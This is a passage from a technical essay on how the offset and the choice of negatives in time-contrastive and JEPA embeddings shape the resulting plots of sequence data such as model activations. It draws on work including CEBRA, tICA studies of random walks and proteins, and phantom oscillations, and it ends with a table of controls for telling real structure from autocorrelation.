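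Held-out data can't expose this effect, because the windows overlap there in the same way. CEBRA recommends making Δ larger than the window, which prevents the encoder from lowering the loss by matching samples that both windows contain. Setting the two equal also works, as in iTuna's example, which uses ten samples for each. But the plot shows consecutive outputs, whose windows still share nine of their ten samples. An encoder that sums over its window will therefore turn white noise into short continuous stretches in which each point resembles its neighbours for up to nine steps, even when this doesn't lower the loss.

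A wide window also makes memorising easier. A window of ten vectors, each with 4,000 activations, gives the encoder 40,000 numbers per output. That is enough for a linear readout to fit any function of time over a text of 10,000 tokens.

The table lists the results for each kind of data and encoder. Unless it says otherwise, the encoder reads one sample at a time.

| Data | Encoder | Training data | Held-out data |
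|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence, Δ = 1 | Memorises every sample | Smooth curve (derived) | No output for new samples (derived) |
| Any sequence, Δ = 10 | Memorises every sample | Ten unaligned chains, with jumps between neighbouring steps (derived) | No output for new samples (derived) |
| White noise, Δ = 1 | Flexible | Smooth curve (derived) | Scattered points (derived) |
| White noise, Δ = 1 | Ten-sample window, no overfitting | Smooth only over stretches of about ten steps (derived) | Same as in training (derived) |
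| Random walk in one or two dimensions | Continuous, not steep enough to memorise | Short steps, but jagged and self-crossing (derived) | Same, within the range covered in training (derived) |
| Random walk with more dimensions than steps, Δ = 1 | Linear | Smooth cosines (derived) | Jagged walk (derived) |
| Rat recordings with shuffled labels, tested by Schneider and colleagues | CEBRA, label-guided, ten-sample window | Sphere covered without structure, high loss (measured) | Position decoding fails (measured) |
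| Shuffled rat and monkey recordings, tested by jgraving | CEBRA, label-guided, large and trained for long | Consistent with the real data's embedding, low loss (measured) | Validation split reveals the overfitting (measured) |
| Photographs, tested by Rabin and colleagues | Image network trained for 5,000 passes | Loss stays below the held-out loss (measured) | Positive pairs move apart (measured) |

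## What changes between a small offset and a large one?

The effect of an offset depends on its length relative to the correlation time. An AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 has a correlation time of 99.5 steps, so offsets of 1, 10 and 100 cover about a hundredth, a tenth and all of it. Samples Δ steps apart have correlation r = 0.99^Δ and mutual information −½ log(1 − r²). The first three eigenvalues after that of the constant function are r, r² and r³. The last column gives the spread of the positive around its expected value given the anchor, √(1 − r²), where 1 is the spread of a random sample.

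| Δ | First eigenvalue | Second | Third | Mutual information (nats) | Spread of the positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

At Δ = 1, the positive is very close to the reference, so the loss favors an encoder that can distinguish nearby values. At Δ = 100, the positive could be nearly anywhere, and only coarse information about whether the reference is high or low helps to identify it.

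With several dimensions, the task at Δ = 1 is nearly trivial. Mutual information adds up over independent dimensions, so ten independent copies of the process have 19.6 nats of mutual information at Δ = 1. Picking one positive out of 513 candidates takes only log 513, or 6.24 nats. An encoder could do this almost perfectly with about half of the ten dimensions and would gain little from encoding the rest. At Δ = 100, the ten dimensions together have 0.72 nats, and encoding each one still helps.

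Small offsets also keep fast detail. Suppose the activations contain a second, independent process with ρ = 0.9 and a correlation time of 9.5 steps. This process might carry information about the current phrase or be noise that lasts a few tokens, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Noise that is independent from token to token drops out at any offset. With enough outputs, a spectral embedding trained at Δ = 1 gives the fast process a spread of 0.95 and the slow one a spread of nearly 1. At Δ = 10, the spreads are 0.59 and 0.95. At Δ = 100, they are 0.005 and 0.6, so the fast process is too small to see in the plot.

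For a reversible Markov process and enough outputs, the distance between two points in an embedding trained at offset Δ measures how differently the sequence is likely to continue Δ/2 steps later. This follows from a distance that Noé and Clementi (2015) define in *Kinetic distance and kinetic maps from molecular dynamics simulation*. Two states of a molecule are far apart if the probabilities of its states a time τ later depend strongly on which of the two it started from. To plot this distance, they multiply each eigenfunction by its eigenvalue at lag τ. The spectral loss multiplies each eigenfunction by the square root of its eigenvalue at lag Δ, and the square root of λ^Δ is λ^(Δ/2), the eigenvalue at lag Δ/2.

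One of Noé and Clementi's examples switches between two states with probability 0.01 per step, which gives a time scale of 49.5 steps. A spectral embedding would place the two states 1.81 apart at Δ = 10 and 0.73 apart at Δ = 100. At Δ = 500, they would be 0.01 apart, because the current state has almost no effect on the state 250 steps later.

Far beyond the correlation time, chance takes over. At Δ = 300, the AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 has a lag correlation of 0.05. In a recording of 10,000 steps, the standard error of an autocorrelation at such long lags is about

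$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)\,T}} = 0.10,$$

by a standard formula due to Bartlett. The real correlation is half the size of a typical accident, so an encoder with many inputs will fit the accidents instead.

### A cycle of 40 steps

In an AR(1) process, a larger offset only weakens the signal. In a periodic sequence, it can change which samples the encoder puts together.

Suppose a sequence repeats every 40 steps, as activations might over a table whose rows take 40 tokens each. The phase θ is the position within the cycle, as an angle. The basic wave, cos θ, has a lag correlation of cos(2πΔ/40). Any other function of the phase is a sum of waves cos kθ and sin kθ, each of which repeats k times per cycle and has a lag correlation of cos(2πkΔ/40).

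| Δ | Lag correlation of the basic wave | What positive pairs join | Embedding with the best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Neighbouring phases | One loop per cycle |
| 10 | 0 | Phases a quarter of a cycle apart | Four loops per cycle |
| 20 | −1 | Opposite phases | Two loops per cycle |
| 40 | 1 | Identical phases | No preference |

At Δ = 20, every odd k gives −1 and every even k gives 1, so the slowest wave that the loss rewards is k = 2. This wave has the same value at opposite phases. The first token of each row therefore shares a point with the twenty-first, the second with the twenty-second, and so on.

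The size of the effect can be calculated for an encoder whose two-dimensional output lies on the unit circle. If the embedding goes round once per cycle, the two members of every positive pair lie at opposite points, which is the worst possible arrangement. If it goes round twice, they coincide. Both embeddings spread the samples evenly over the circle, so their repulsion terms are equal, and at τ = 0.1 the loss is 20 lower for the double loop. The double loop would look like a clean cycle with a period of 20 steps, although nothing in the sequence repeats after 20 steps.

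At Δ = 10, the waves with k = 1 and k = 3 have a correlation of 0, and k = 2 has a correlation of −1. The slowest wave with a correlation of 1 is k = 4, which maps four different phases to the same point. At Δ = 40, all the waves have a correlation of 1, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. With a little random drift in the phase, the loss favours the single loop (k = 1), because drift lowers the correlation of fast waves more than slow ones.

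### Random walks and proteins at different lags

A random walk has no cycle, but a large offset can produce one. Schultze and Grubmüller studied this for tICA by simulating 20,000 random walks of 1,000 steps in 50 dimensions and computing the typical first two projections for a range of lags.

At short lags, the projections are the first two slow cosines. From a lag of about 90, higher frequencies start to replace the second cosine, and beyond 150 they also replace the first. After that, both projections are waves whose frequency slowly falls as the lag grows.

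The reason is a competition between two kinds of function. A slow cosine changes a little over τ steps, and by more as τ grows. At a lag of 90, the correlation of the second cosine has fallen to roughly 0.8. A wave with period τ would not change at all over τ steps, but a linear readout of a 50-dimensional walk can only produce a rough copy of it. The copy improves as the period gets longer, so its correlation rises with the lag until it overtakes the cosines. (Schultze and Grubmüller list the periods of these waves as τ, 2τ, 3τ and so on. This is probably a slip for τ, τ/2, τ/3, since a wave with period 2τ has a correlation of −1 at lag τ.)

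The leading eigenvectors swap order at the lag where the two correlations cross, so the plot changes abruptly. In high dimensions the change is discontinuous. Two analysts who chose lags on either side of the crossing would get plots of the same recording that hardly resemble each other.

More dimensions allow better copies of the wave, so the jump comes at smaller lags. For walks with between about 150 dimensions and half as many dimensions as steps, Schultze and Grubmüller found that the critical lags are roughly proportional to n/√d, where n is the number of steps and d the number of dimensions. They had no proof, but a rough argument gives the same rule. At lag τ, the slowest cosine loses about π²τ²/(2n²) of its correlation. To copy a wave with period τ, a readout can spend half of its dimensions on cancelling the slowest d/2 cosines and use the other half to add up the wave. The faster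 cosines that remain then cost the copy about 16n²/(τ²d²) of its correlation. The two losses are equal at

$$\tau \approx 1.3\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{d}},$$

which is 190 steps for n = 1,000 and d = 50. The simulations put the change in the first projection at a little over 150.

Scaling up the simulated values to a random walk of 10,000 steps with 1,000 independent dimensions gives lags of about 200 and 340 for the two changes. An offset of 10 is far below both, so a linear encoder should still produce the slow cosines. The rule fails when there are as many dimensions as steps, because the readout can then produce functions that repeat perfectly at any lag.

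The weighting of samples also affects the result. When the usual version of tICA computes the variance, it gives samples near the two ends half weight, because they belong to one pair instead of two. When Schultze and Grubmüller weighted all samples equally, the slow cosines turned into sines with twice the frequency. With equal weights, a function's values near the ends count fully toward its variance but appear in only half as many pairs, so the best functions are close to zero at both ends. Contrastive training involves a similar choice, since the negatives can come from the whole recording or only from samples that belong to pairs.

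Schultze and Grubmüller then compared the walks with simulations of two real proteins. Each simulation covered one microsecond and had 90,000 snapshots left after they dropped the start. The projections of the larger protein, which has 330 amino acids, were very similar to those of a 40-dimensional random walk over the whole range of lags, including the abrupt changes. Both sets of plots contained apparent clusters at the same lags. A random walk has no stable states, so most of the clusters are probably accidents, although researchers usually interpret such clusters as stable shapes of the molecule.

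The smaller protein, with 34 amino acids, gave three clusters and no cosine-like curve. Apparently a microsecond was long enough for it to settle into one or more stable shapes, but too short for the larger protein to do so. Two proteins are too few to tell whether size is the cause, and Schultze and Grubmüller leave that question open.

The number 40 came from trying different dimensions until the walk matched the protein. The paper suggests using it as an estimate of how many dimensions the protein's motion effectively has. The match is somewhat less surprising because 40 was chosen to produce it, and walks of other dimensions matched less well.

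### Adding a dynamics model

CEBRA-Time compares the embedding of the reference directly with that of the positive. In effect, it predicts that the sequence will stay where it is. This prediction is good one step ahead but often poor thirty steps ahead.

A learned dynamics model can fix this problem by transforming the reference's embedding, before the comparison, into a prediction of where the sequence will be Δ steps later. For the 40-step cycle, rotating the embedding by 90 degrees predicts the positive exactly at Δ = 10, and rotating it by 180 degrees does so at Δ = 20. In both cases, the single loop fits the pairs perfectly, and the encoder no longer has to merge phases.

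*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a contrastive encoder with a suitable dynamics model recovers both the hidden variables and their dynamics, up to a linear transformation and a shift. Without such a model, the encoder can't recover the dynamics unless the hidden variables only drift at random.

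In the simulations, a few hidden variables followed known rules, and the encoder received a scrambled, 50-dimensional version of them. When three hidden variables rotated by 5 degrees per step in each plane, an encoder without a dynamics model explained 74% of their variance, and one with a linear dynamics model explained 99%. For the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, an encoder without a dynamics model explained 41% of the variance, and one with a model that switches between many linear rules explained 94%.

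The plain encoder did well when random noise moved the variables more than the dynamics did. On a noisy version of the Lorenz system with smaller steps, it explained 99.7% of the variance. González Laiz and colleagues suggest that this explains why CEBRA-Time succeeds. It may also explain why the offset matters, although they kept the offset at 1 in these simulations. In a steady rotation, the angle between reference and positive grows in proportion to Δ, while accumulated noise grows only with the square root of Δ, so a larger offset makes the dynamics more prominent relative to the noise.

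González Laiz and colleagues varied the offset on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that watched the same 30-second film ten times. They used offsets of 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 samples, at 30 samples per second. For each offset, they trained five encoders with a linear dynamics model and five without on the first nine showings, then measured how well the embeddings of one run predicted those of another on the tenth. At an offset of 1, the two kinds of encoder did equally well. At all larger offsets, the encoders with a dynamics model agreed better with each other, and their advantage was greatest at 30 samples, or one second. The researchers explain that the further ahead the model has to predict, the less the future resembles the present.

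Agreement between runs doesn't measure accuracy, which can't be checked here because nobody knows the true hidden variables of a mouse's visual cortex. Still, when the researchers shuffled the samples within each showing, agreement was low on both the training data and the tenth showing, so the encoders were not simply memorising. Overlapping inputs also complicate the experiment. Each encoder took five samples spaced five steps apart as input, so the two members of a positive pair shared four samples at an offset of 5, three at 10, two at 15 and one at 20. They shared none at 25 and 30, so shared samples can't explain the large advantage at those offsets.

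### Drawing the offset at random

Some researchers draw the offset from a distribution instead of fixing it. CEBRA's list of offsets is the simplest case. The spectral loss then averages the lag correlations, weighting each by how often its offset is drawn.

Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, in *Inference via Interpolation* (2024), draw each positive from a random future step, with probabilities that shrink by a constant factor γ for every further step. This is a geometric distribution, and by their definition it includes an offset of zero. If the mean offset is m, a function with a one-step eigenvalue of λ has an average correlation of

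$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\lambda^k = \frac{1}{1+m(1-\lambda)}.$$

This falls much more slowly than λ^m when λ is small, so fast features keep more of their weight than at a fixed offset of m.

*TEX-MEX* (Radhakrishnan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from wearable and medical sensors, such as pulse and brain waves. It draws one offset for each batch from a Gaussian distribution, forwards or backwards in time, and redraws it if it is shorter than one input window or longer than 2.5 standard deviations. The lower limit keeps a window from overlapping its shifted version.

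The next table compares average lag correlations under four schemes. The comparison assumes a score without a dynamics model and omits the limits that Radhakrishnan and colleagues place on the Gaussian.

| Offsets | Slow process, ρ = 0.99 | Fast process, ρ = 0.9 | Basic wave of the 40-step cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1, 10 or 100 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Geometric, mean 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
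| Gaussian, average size 10 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The biggest difference is in the last column. At offsets of 1, 10 and 100, the basic wave has correlations of 0.99, 0 and −1, which nearly cancel. The wave that goes round four times per cycle averages 0.94, so the encoder would still merge four phases, even with three offsets instead of one. Under a geometric or Gaussian distribution, the average is positive for a wave of any period and always higher for slower waves, so the encoder favours the single loop. The limits on the Gaussian can undo this for cycles only a few windows long, because they exclude the shortest offsets.

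Neither group tested its distribution against a fixed offset. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted to predict and plan, and they also use a learned matrix as a dynamics model. They do so because a symmetric score would make getting from one state to another as likely as getting back, and climbing a mountain is harder than sledding down it. They prove that if the embeddings have a Gaussian distribution and training reaches its optimum, the embeddings follow an AR(1) process. When the matrix is the identity and regularisation is weak, the expected path between two known points is a straight line, but this is an average over many possible paths, each as jagged as any other AR(1) path.

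Radhakrishnan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time on glucose measurements. Fixing the offset at zero hurt performance most, lowering one classification score from 0.98 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. None of the variants used any other fixed offset. Random offsets were not enough on their own. The full method pulls each window towards the shifted versions of all similar windows, and performance dropped sharply when each window was pulled only towards its own shifted version.

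Their experiments show that the best time scale depends on the signal. They chose the standard deviation of the offset by performance on held-out data, and the best values were 1 window for the optical pulse signal, 2 for brain waves, and 8 for both heart recordings and body movement.

### Choosing an offset from the autocorrelation

CEBRA's usage guide describes the offset as a way to set the "time-scale of interest". Activation trajectories usually have no labels to predict, so that time scale has to come from the data.

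The loss can't replace labels for choosing the offset, because picking the lowest loss would nearly always mean picking the smallest offset. In a Markov process, samples further apart never share more information than samples closer together, so the lowest achievable loss rises with the offset. For three independent AR(1) dimensions with ρ = 0.99, it is 5.9 below the baseline at Δ = 1 and 0.2 below at Δ = 100.

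The autocorrelation function is a better guide and requires no training. The autocorrelation of the whole vector can mislead, so it is better to plot the function separately for several leading principal components or tICA projections. If the slow process with ρ = 0.99 and the fast one with ρ = 0.9 each make up half the variance, the total autocorrelation falls by a factor of e in about 34 steps, which matches neither process's correlation time. On a logarithmic scale, the autocorrelation of a single AR(1) process is a straight line, while that of this mixture falls steeply at first and then more gradually. The two slopes give the two correlation times.

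To keep a slow process with correlation time t_s and suppress a fast one with correlation time t_f, a sensible choice is the offset at which their lag correlations differ most. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{\ln(t_s/t_f)}{1/t_f - 1/t_s}.$$

For correlation times of 99.5 and 9.5 steps, the gap between the two correlations is widest at an offset of about 25 steps, where they are 0.78 and 0.07. At Δ = 1 they differ by only 0.09. A wide gap also tightens Balestriero and LeCun's bound on how far the embedding can move.

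The recording length sets an upper limit on the offset, because the correlation at that lag should be at least twice its standard error. For ρ = 0.99 and 10,000 steps, this means a correlation of at least 0.2 and an offset of at most 160 steps. The width of the encoder's input window sets a lower limit. If the autocorrelation function oscillates, the sequence probably has a cycle, and a fixed offset should be well below a quarter of its period. An offset of one full period also works if the phase is somewhat noisy. An analyst who needs a longer range can avoid the problem with cycles by drawing offsets from a geometric distribution.

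For a random walk, this method has no answer, because a random walk has no correlation time. Its measured autocorrelation still falls smoothly and can look like that of an AR(1) process. If s is the lag as a fraction of the recording length, the expected sample autocovariance, divided by the expected sample variance, is

$$r(s) = (1-s)(1-4s+2s^2).$$

This autocorrelation falls by a factor of e at a lag of 15% of the recording and reaches zero at 29%, however long the recording is. Repeating the calculation on the first half of the data is a simple check. If the apparent correlation time also halves, it reflects the length of the recording, and so would any offset based on it.

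## Which slow variable does the curve follow when there are several?

A variable lowers the loss only if it persists over Δ steps and also differs between the positive and the negatives. The offset controls persistence, and the choice of negatives controls the difference. If the negatives come from a distribution q, it takes the place of p(x′) in the best score:

$$s^*(x,x') = \log\frac{p_\Delta(x'|x)}{q(x'|x)} + c(x).$$

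A variable that the negatives always share with the positive cancels from this ratio, however slow it is.

When one encoder is trained on 100 texts of 500 tokens each, with negatives drawn from all of them, the slowest variable is the identity of the text. It never changes within a text, so its eigenvalue is 1 at every offset. As with separate chains, the best three-dimensional spectral embedding maps each text to a single point and has no outputs left to represent changes within a text. Identity also carries log 100, or 4.6 nats, of information, compared with 0.85 nats for an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 at Δ = 10.

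Joining the texts end to end in one array adds another slow variable, the order in which the files were loaded. At Δ = 10, about 2% of the positive pairs then start in one text and end in the next, which links the texts in a row. A half-cosine across the 100 texts, constant within each, has a lag correlation of 0.99999, so the curve can follow the loading order.

Within a single text, identity is constant, so it can't separate anything. The slowest variable that still changes is often the time since the start, which the free responses track.

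### A moving dot on a fixed background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, first reported this failure in JEPAs. A JEPA trains an encoder together with a predictor, which predicts the embedding of the next observation from the embedding of the current one. Sobal and colleagues used 17-frame films of a dot moving around a square, and also gave the predictor each of the dot's moves. The background was either random pixels or a photograph. In some films it changed at every frame, while in others it stayed the same throughout the film but differed from film to film.

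After training, the models were tested on whether a linear readout of their embeddings could locate the dot. The JEPAs did at least as well as models trained to reconstruct the image when the background changed, but failed when it was fixed, even with separate tuning for each noise level.

Another experiment used three dots. The known moves controlled one, another moved unpredictably and the third stood still. A JEPA trained with InfoNCE located the stationary dot to within 0.025 of the square's width, but its error for each moving dot was 0.193, compared with 0.304 for always guessing the centre. A version trained with VICReg's penalties had an error of 0.277 for the controlled dot, worse than the 0.235 of an untrained network. The images contained enough information to locate the controlled dot, since a reconstruction model did so to within 0.021.

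Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by describing a simple way for the encoder to minimize both losses. If it encodes only the background, every frame of a film gets the same embedding, and predicting no change is always correct. The embeddings are also well spread out because backgrounds differ between films. This shows that the useless solution is optimal, but not that training will find it. The controlled dot is also perfectly predictable from the moves, yet the trained encoders mostly left it out.

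### Two ways of drawing negatives

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, traced the failure to the negatives. They repeated the moving-dot experiment with the InfoNCE version of the JEPA and added a second system, a swinging pendulum, with 1,000 real films of 60 frames each for training. For the pendulum they used a different method, DySIB, which compresses two frames at a time into a few numbers.

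To every pixel they added noise that follows an AR(1) process, independently of the other pixels. This let them set the noise's correlation time anywhere between zero, where the pattern is new at each frame, and infinity, where it stays fixed for the whole film. They then compared two sets of negatives:

- frames at the same time step from other films, which is the standard choice for both methods;
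- frames at other times from the same film.

The same encoders were also trained directly on the dot's position or the pendulum's angle. This supervised baseline shows how much of the error comes from the noise hiding the object.

When the noise pattern was fixed and the negatives came from other films, the error on both systems rose towards chance as the noise got stronger. With negatives from the same film, the error stayed close to the supervised baseline at every noise strength. When the pattern changed at each frame, both choices of negatives worked.

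In the two-dimensional embeddings of the pendulum without noise, the points form a ring, and position on the ring gives the pendulum's angle. With a fixed pattern and negatives from other films, the ring breaks into clusters, one for each film. Each film still traces an arc that follows the pendulum's local motion, but the arcs don't line up, so the same position in the plot can correspond to different angles. Using negatives from the same film restores the ring. A smooth path for each text is therefore weak evidence that the texts share a process.

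Between the two extremes, the error rises steadily with the noise's correlation time when the negatives come from other films. With negatives from the same film, the error is low at both extremes and peaks where the correlation time is about 17 frames, the length of the film. This peak is large only for strong noise, and is barely visible when the brightest noise pixels are up to about twice as bright as the dot.

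The AR(1) formula helps explain the peak. Noise with a correlation time of 17 frames has about 26% of its variance within a 17-frame film and changes slowly enough to be predictable. With a correlation time of 170 frames, only 3% of the variance is within a film, and the rest is the same in the positive and the negatives. Very fast noise varies a lot within a film but doesn't last until the next frame.

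Gulati and Nemenman measured how the peak error, the worst over all correlation times, changed with film length at a noise strength of 3. It stayed near chance at every length when the negatives came from other films, but fell towards the supervised baseline as films got longer when they came from the same film. The fall was roughly a power of the length, which they can't yet explain theoretically.

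The reported errors for the dot come from the best of 50 combinations of training settings, chosen by how well the readout located the dot. Someone embedding activations usually has no true position to use for choosing settings, so they should expect less reliable results.

### Negatives as conditioning

Each choice of negatives holds one variable fixed in the comparison, which Gulati and Nemenman express as conditional mutual information. With negatives from the same time step, training favors information that the two members of a positive pair share once the time is known, and with negatives from the same trajectory, it favors what the pair shares once the trajectory is known.

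Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, give the corresponding formula. Let X be the reference, X⁺ its positive and C a variable that can be read from X. Then

$$I(X;X^+) = I(C;X^+) + I(X;X^+\,|\,C).$$

Holding C fixed removes the first term on the right. When C is the identity of one of 100 texts, this term is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the activations determine each token's exact position in a 500-token text, the term for position is log 500, or 6.2 nats.

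| Source of negatives | What the positive and negatives share | Slow variables that still lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other trajectories, same time step | Elapsed time | Trajectory identity, fixed background |
| Same trajectory, other times | Trajectory identity, fixed background | Elapsed time, slow drift |
| All trajectories, all times | Nothing | All of the above |

CEBRA-Time's random negatives correspond to the second row for a single text, and to the third for several texts joined into one array.

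Ziarko and colleagues found the same failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. Each training game had its own walls, and negatives came from other games. The encoder picked out the positive almost perfectly, but its embeddings formed a tight cluster for each maze, and distances between them were a poor guide to the number of moves between two positions. Recognising the walls was enough to solve the training task, so encoding the boxes could improve performance on it very little.

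To fix this, they drew two positive pairs from each game in a batch, so that some negatives came from the same game. The embeddings then reflected progress through the puzzle. The rank correlation between distance and time also rose on recordings of a robotic hand, where nothing as obvious as a wall pattern stays fixed. It went from between 0.5 and 0.8 to above 0.9.

However, using only negatives from the same game made the Sokoban results worse, whereas Gulati and Nemenman did well using only negatives from the same trajectory. The difference is probably due to how much of the state space each sequence covers. Gulati and Nemenman warn that their method needs each trajectory to visit a representative part of the possible states. The dot moves widely across its square, while one game of Sokoban visits a tiny fraction of the possible positions. A single text may be more like the game than the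 dot in how little it covers.

Gulati and Nemenman also warn about periodic motion. If a trajectory lasts longer than one period, negatives from the same trajectory can push apart moments when the system is in the same state. An encoder can separate such moments only if the samples also contain something that doesn't repeat, such as a slow drift. The drift would then separate successive cycles, and the embedding would be a spiral. They suggest keeping trajectories within one period, which is difficult when the period is unknown. Their evidence is limited to two systems with few hidden variables and to InfoNCE-type losses.

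### The same choice without negatives

Some JEPAs use no negatives and instead push the distribution of embeddings towards a fixed shape, usually a Gaussian. The same choice arises here, because the distribution can be taken across trajectories or along time. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on simple video games. It scored how well a readout could recover each object, where 0 is perfect and about 1 is no better than guessing the average.

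In a game where a dinosaur jumps over a cactus, the two options gave nearly opposite results after tuning. Shaping the distribution across episodes kept the sky, the clouds and the hearts (errors of 0.06 or less) but mostly lost the dinosaur (0.75) and the cactus (0.99). Shaping it along time kept the dinosaur and the cactus (0.005 or less) but lost the other three (0.97 or more). Pooling both directions kept everything in a game of Pong, but only some of the objects in the dinosaur game. Shaping along time is not a reliable fix, since it lost every object in a golf game.

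*H-JEPA* (2026) proves a general version of the argument by Sobal and colleagues. A penalty that depends only on the distribution of single embeddings, regardless of time, can't rule out an encoder that represents only the background. The proof assumes a continuous range of backgrounds. The failure can't occur if every trajectory has the same background, because the background then doesn't spread the embeddings out.

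The paper also measures the failure as the share of the embedding's variance that lies within trajectories. In robot films whose scenes changed from one episode to the next, this share fell to between 0.8% and 1.6%. Adding a term that made the encoder capture the robot's actions raised it to 12%. Activation trajectories seldom come with a record of actions, but the variance share can be computed without labels. If the share were near zero for an embedding of many texts, the plot would mostly show which text each point came from.

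### Variables that persist only together

Ranking variables by their own persistence can miss pairs that predict each other. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light that changes at random and a cyclist who obeys it. The light's next colour is unpredictable, but its present colour predicts what the cyclist will do. The paper proves that, of the sets of variables that fit into the embedding, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the one that best predicts its own future. In its experiments, an unpredictable variable became easier to read from the embedding as it became more useful for predicting others.

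A time-contrastive encoder can pick up such a pair even without a predictor. If the light is +1 or −1 at random at each step and the cyclist copies it one step later, each has an autocorrelation of zero, but their sum has an autocorrelation of 0.5 at Δ = 1 and zero at Δ = 2. So a plot made at one offset can follow a variable that disappears at another offset, even when no single activation is autocorrelated.

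### Elapsed time

When negatives come from the same trajectory, the encoder can use elapsed time as a shortcut. Gulati and Nemenman largely avoided this by training one encoder on many films. The noise in each film drifts in its own random direction, so a readout that tracks time in one film fails in the next. Similarly, a linear readout of 4,000 activations can match any chosen sequence of outputs exactly for one text of 500 tokens, but for 100 such texts it would have to satisfy 50,000 equations with only 4,000 weights.

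More texts don't help if the activations encode position in the same way in all of them. *H-JEPA* describes the corresponding problem in films, where its theory can't distinguish a predictably moving clock from a fixed background. Taking negatives from the same position in other texts would remove position but bring back text identity. No choice of negatives removes both completely, since the only sample from the same text at the same position is the positive.

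Elapsed time can also be what a researcher wants to recover. In *Local Temporal Contrasts on Human Motion Data Induce a Latent Geometry*, Abrunhosa Rodrigues and Putze (2026) built sequences of five artificial human movements, such as a jump, a step and a wave. One type of sequence went mostly to the left and the other mostly to the right, and the two types ended with different movements. Positive pairs were either overlapping segments of one movement or segments of neighbouring movements in a sequence. The movements were generated separately, so little except the preferred side stayed constant throughout a sequence, and trajectory identity could hardly serve as a shortcut.

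When training used neighbouring movements as well as overlapping segments, one direction in the embedding recovered the order of the steps better, with the score on test sequences rising from 0.66 to 0.79. Separation between the two types of sequence improved only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.20, while an encoder trained to classify the movements reached 0.35.

The measure of smoothness here is the average cosine between consecutive steps in the embedding. For points in random order it is about −0.5, not 0, because each point ends one step and begins the next. Adding neighbouring movements raised the average from −0.58 to −0.26. The resulting embeddings recovered the order of the movements fairly well but were still more jagged than a random walk, which would score 0.

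## How can real structure be told from autocorrelation?

Geneticists faced a similar question when interpreting maps of genetic variation. From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies across continents and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farmers across Europe. Novembre and Stephens (2008) simulated populations without such migrations, in which people moved only short distances and neighbouring populations were therefore genetically similar. PCA produced much the same gradients and waves, which resemble the sine waves it produces for spatially correlated data in general.

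This result doesn't rule out the migrations. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts that François and colleagues later simulated farmers expanding across Europe and found that the gradient often ran perpendicular to the expansion. So even when a real event leaves a pattern, the obvious interpretation can be wrong.

In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called such waves "phantom oscillations" and traced them to two common properties of data. One is smoothness, because PCA of signals that vary smoothly in time gives oscillating components even if no signal oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare this with an old finding that PCA of photographs gives wave patterns.

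The other property is a shift in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of neurons recorded in separate sessions, all responding with the same bell-shaped signal z(t) but at slightly different moments. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and shift τᵢ, its response is

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

When the data are copies of a bell curve shifted by different amounts, PCA gives the bell as the first component and its slope as the second. The slope rises above zero and then falls below it, like one cycle of a wave. If the shifts average zero and their standard deviation is 30% of the bell's, the second component has about 4.5% as much variance as the first. Pooling texts in which the same event occurs at slightly different tokens could produce this pattern in activations.

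Shinn also found that ordinary cross-validation misses phantom oscillations. New recordings are as smooth as the old ones, so the same waves fit them too.

Knowing what the artefact looks like can also help to rule it out. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) argues that phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and slower components explain more variance. In a network trained on nuclear physics, the first two components of the proton-number embeddings instead separated even numbers from odd. That pattern reverses at every step, so smoothness can't explain it. The same components showed slower periodic patterns too, but these are weaker evidence of real structure.

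### What each control tests

In the table, a sequence passes a control if it does clearly better than the artificial copies or if its result still holds under the check. The last column shows whether an AR(1) process, which has no structure beyond its autocorrelation, would pass.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Would an AR(1) process pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled time order | The vectors and the correlations between activations | All order in time | Yes |
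| AR(1) copies | Covariance, and one correlation time per component | All other order in time | No |
| Random-walk copies | The length of every step | Any relation between steps | Yes, because it returns to its mean |
| Phase-randomised copies | Covariances at every lag | Distinct states, sudden switches, changes in statistics | No |
| Held-out blocks of time | The real sequence | The benefit of memorising | Yes |
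| Sweep over Δ | The real sequence | Dependence on one offset | Yes |
| Agreement between trajectories | What the trajectories share | What is peculiar to one | Yes, if a separate encoder memorises each |

An AR(1) process with ρ = 0.99 has a correlation of 0.90 at Δ = 10. In shuffled copies of 10,000 samples, the correlation is about zero, with a standard error of 0.01. The difference of 90 standard errors shows only that the process is autocorrelated. Zhang and Tong (2022), in *Asymptotic theory of principal component analysis for time series data*, warn against a related mistake, applying PCA's theory for independent data to time series.

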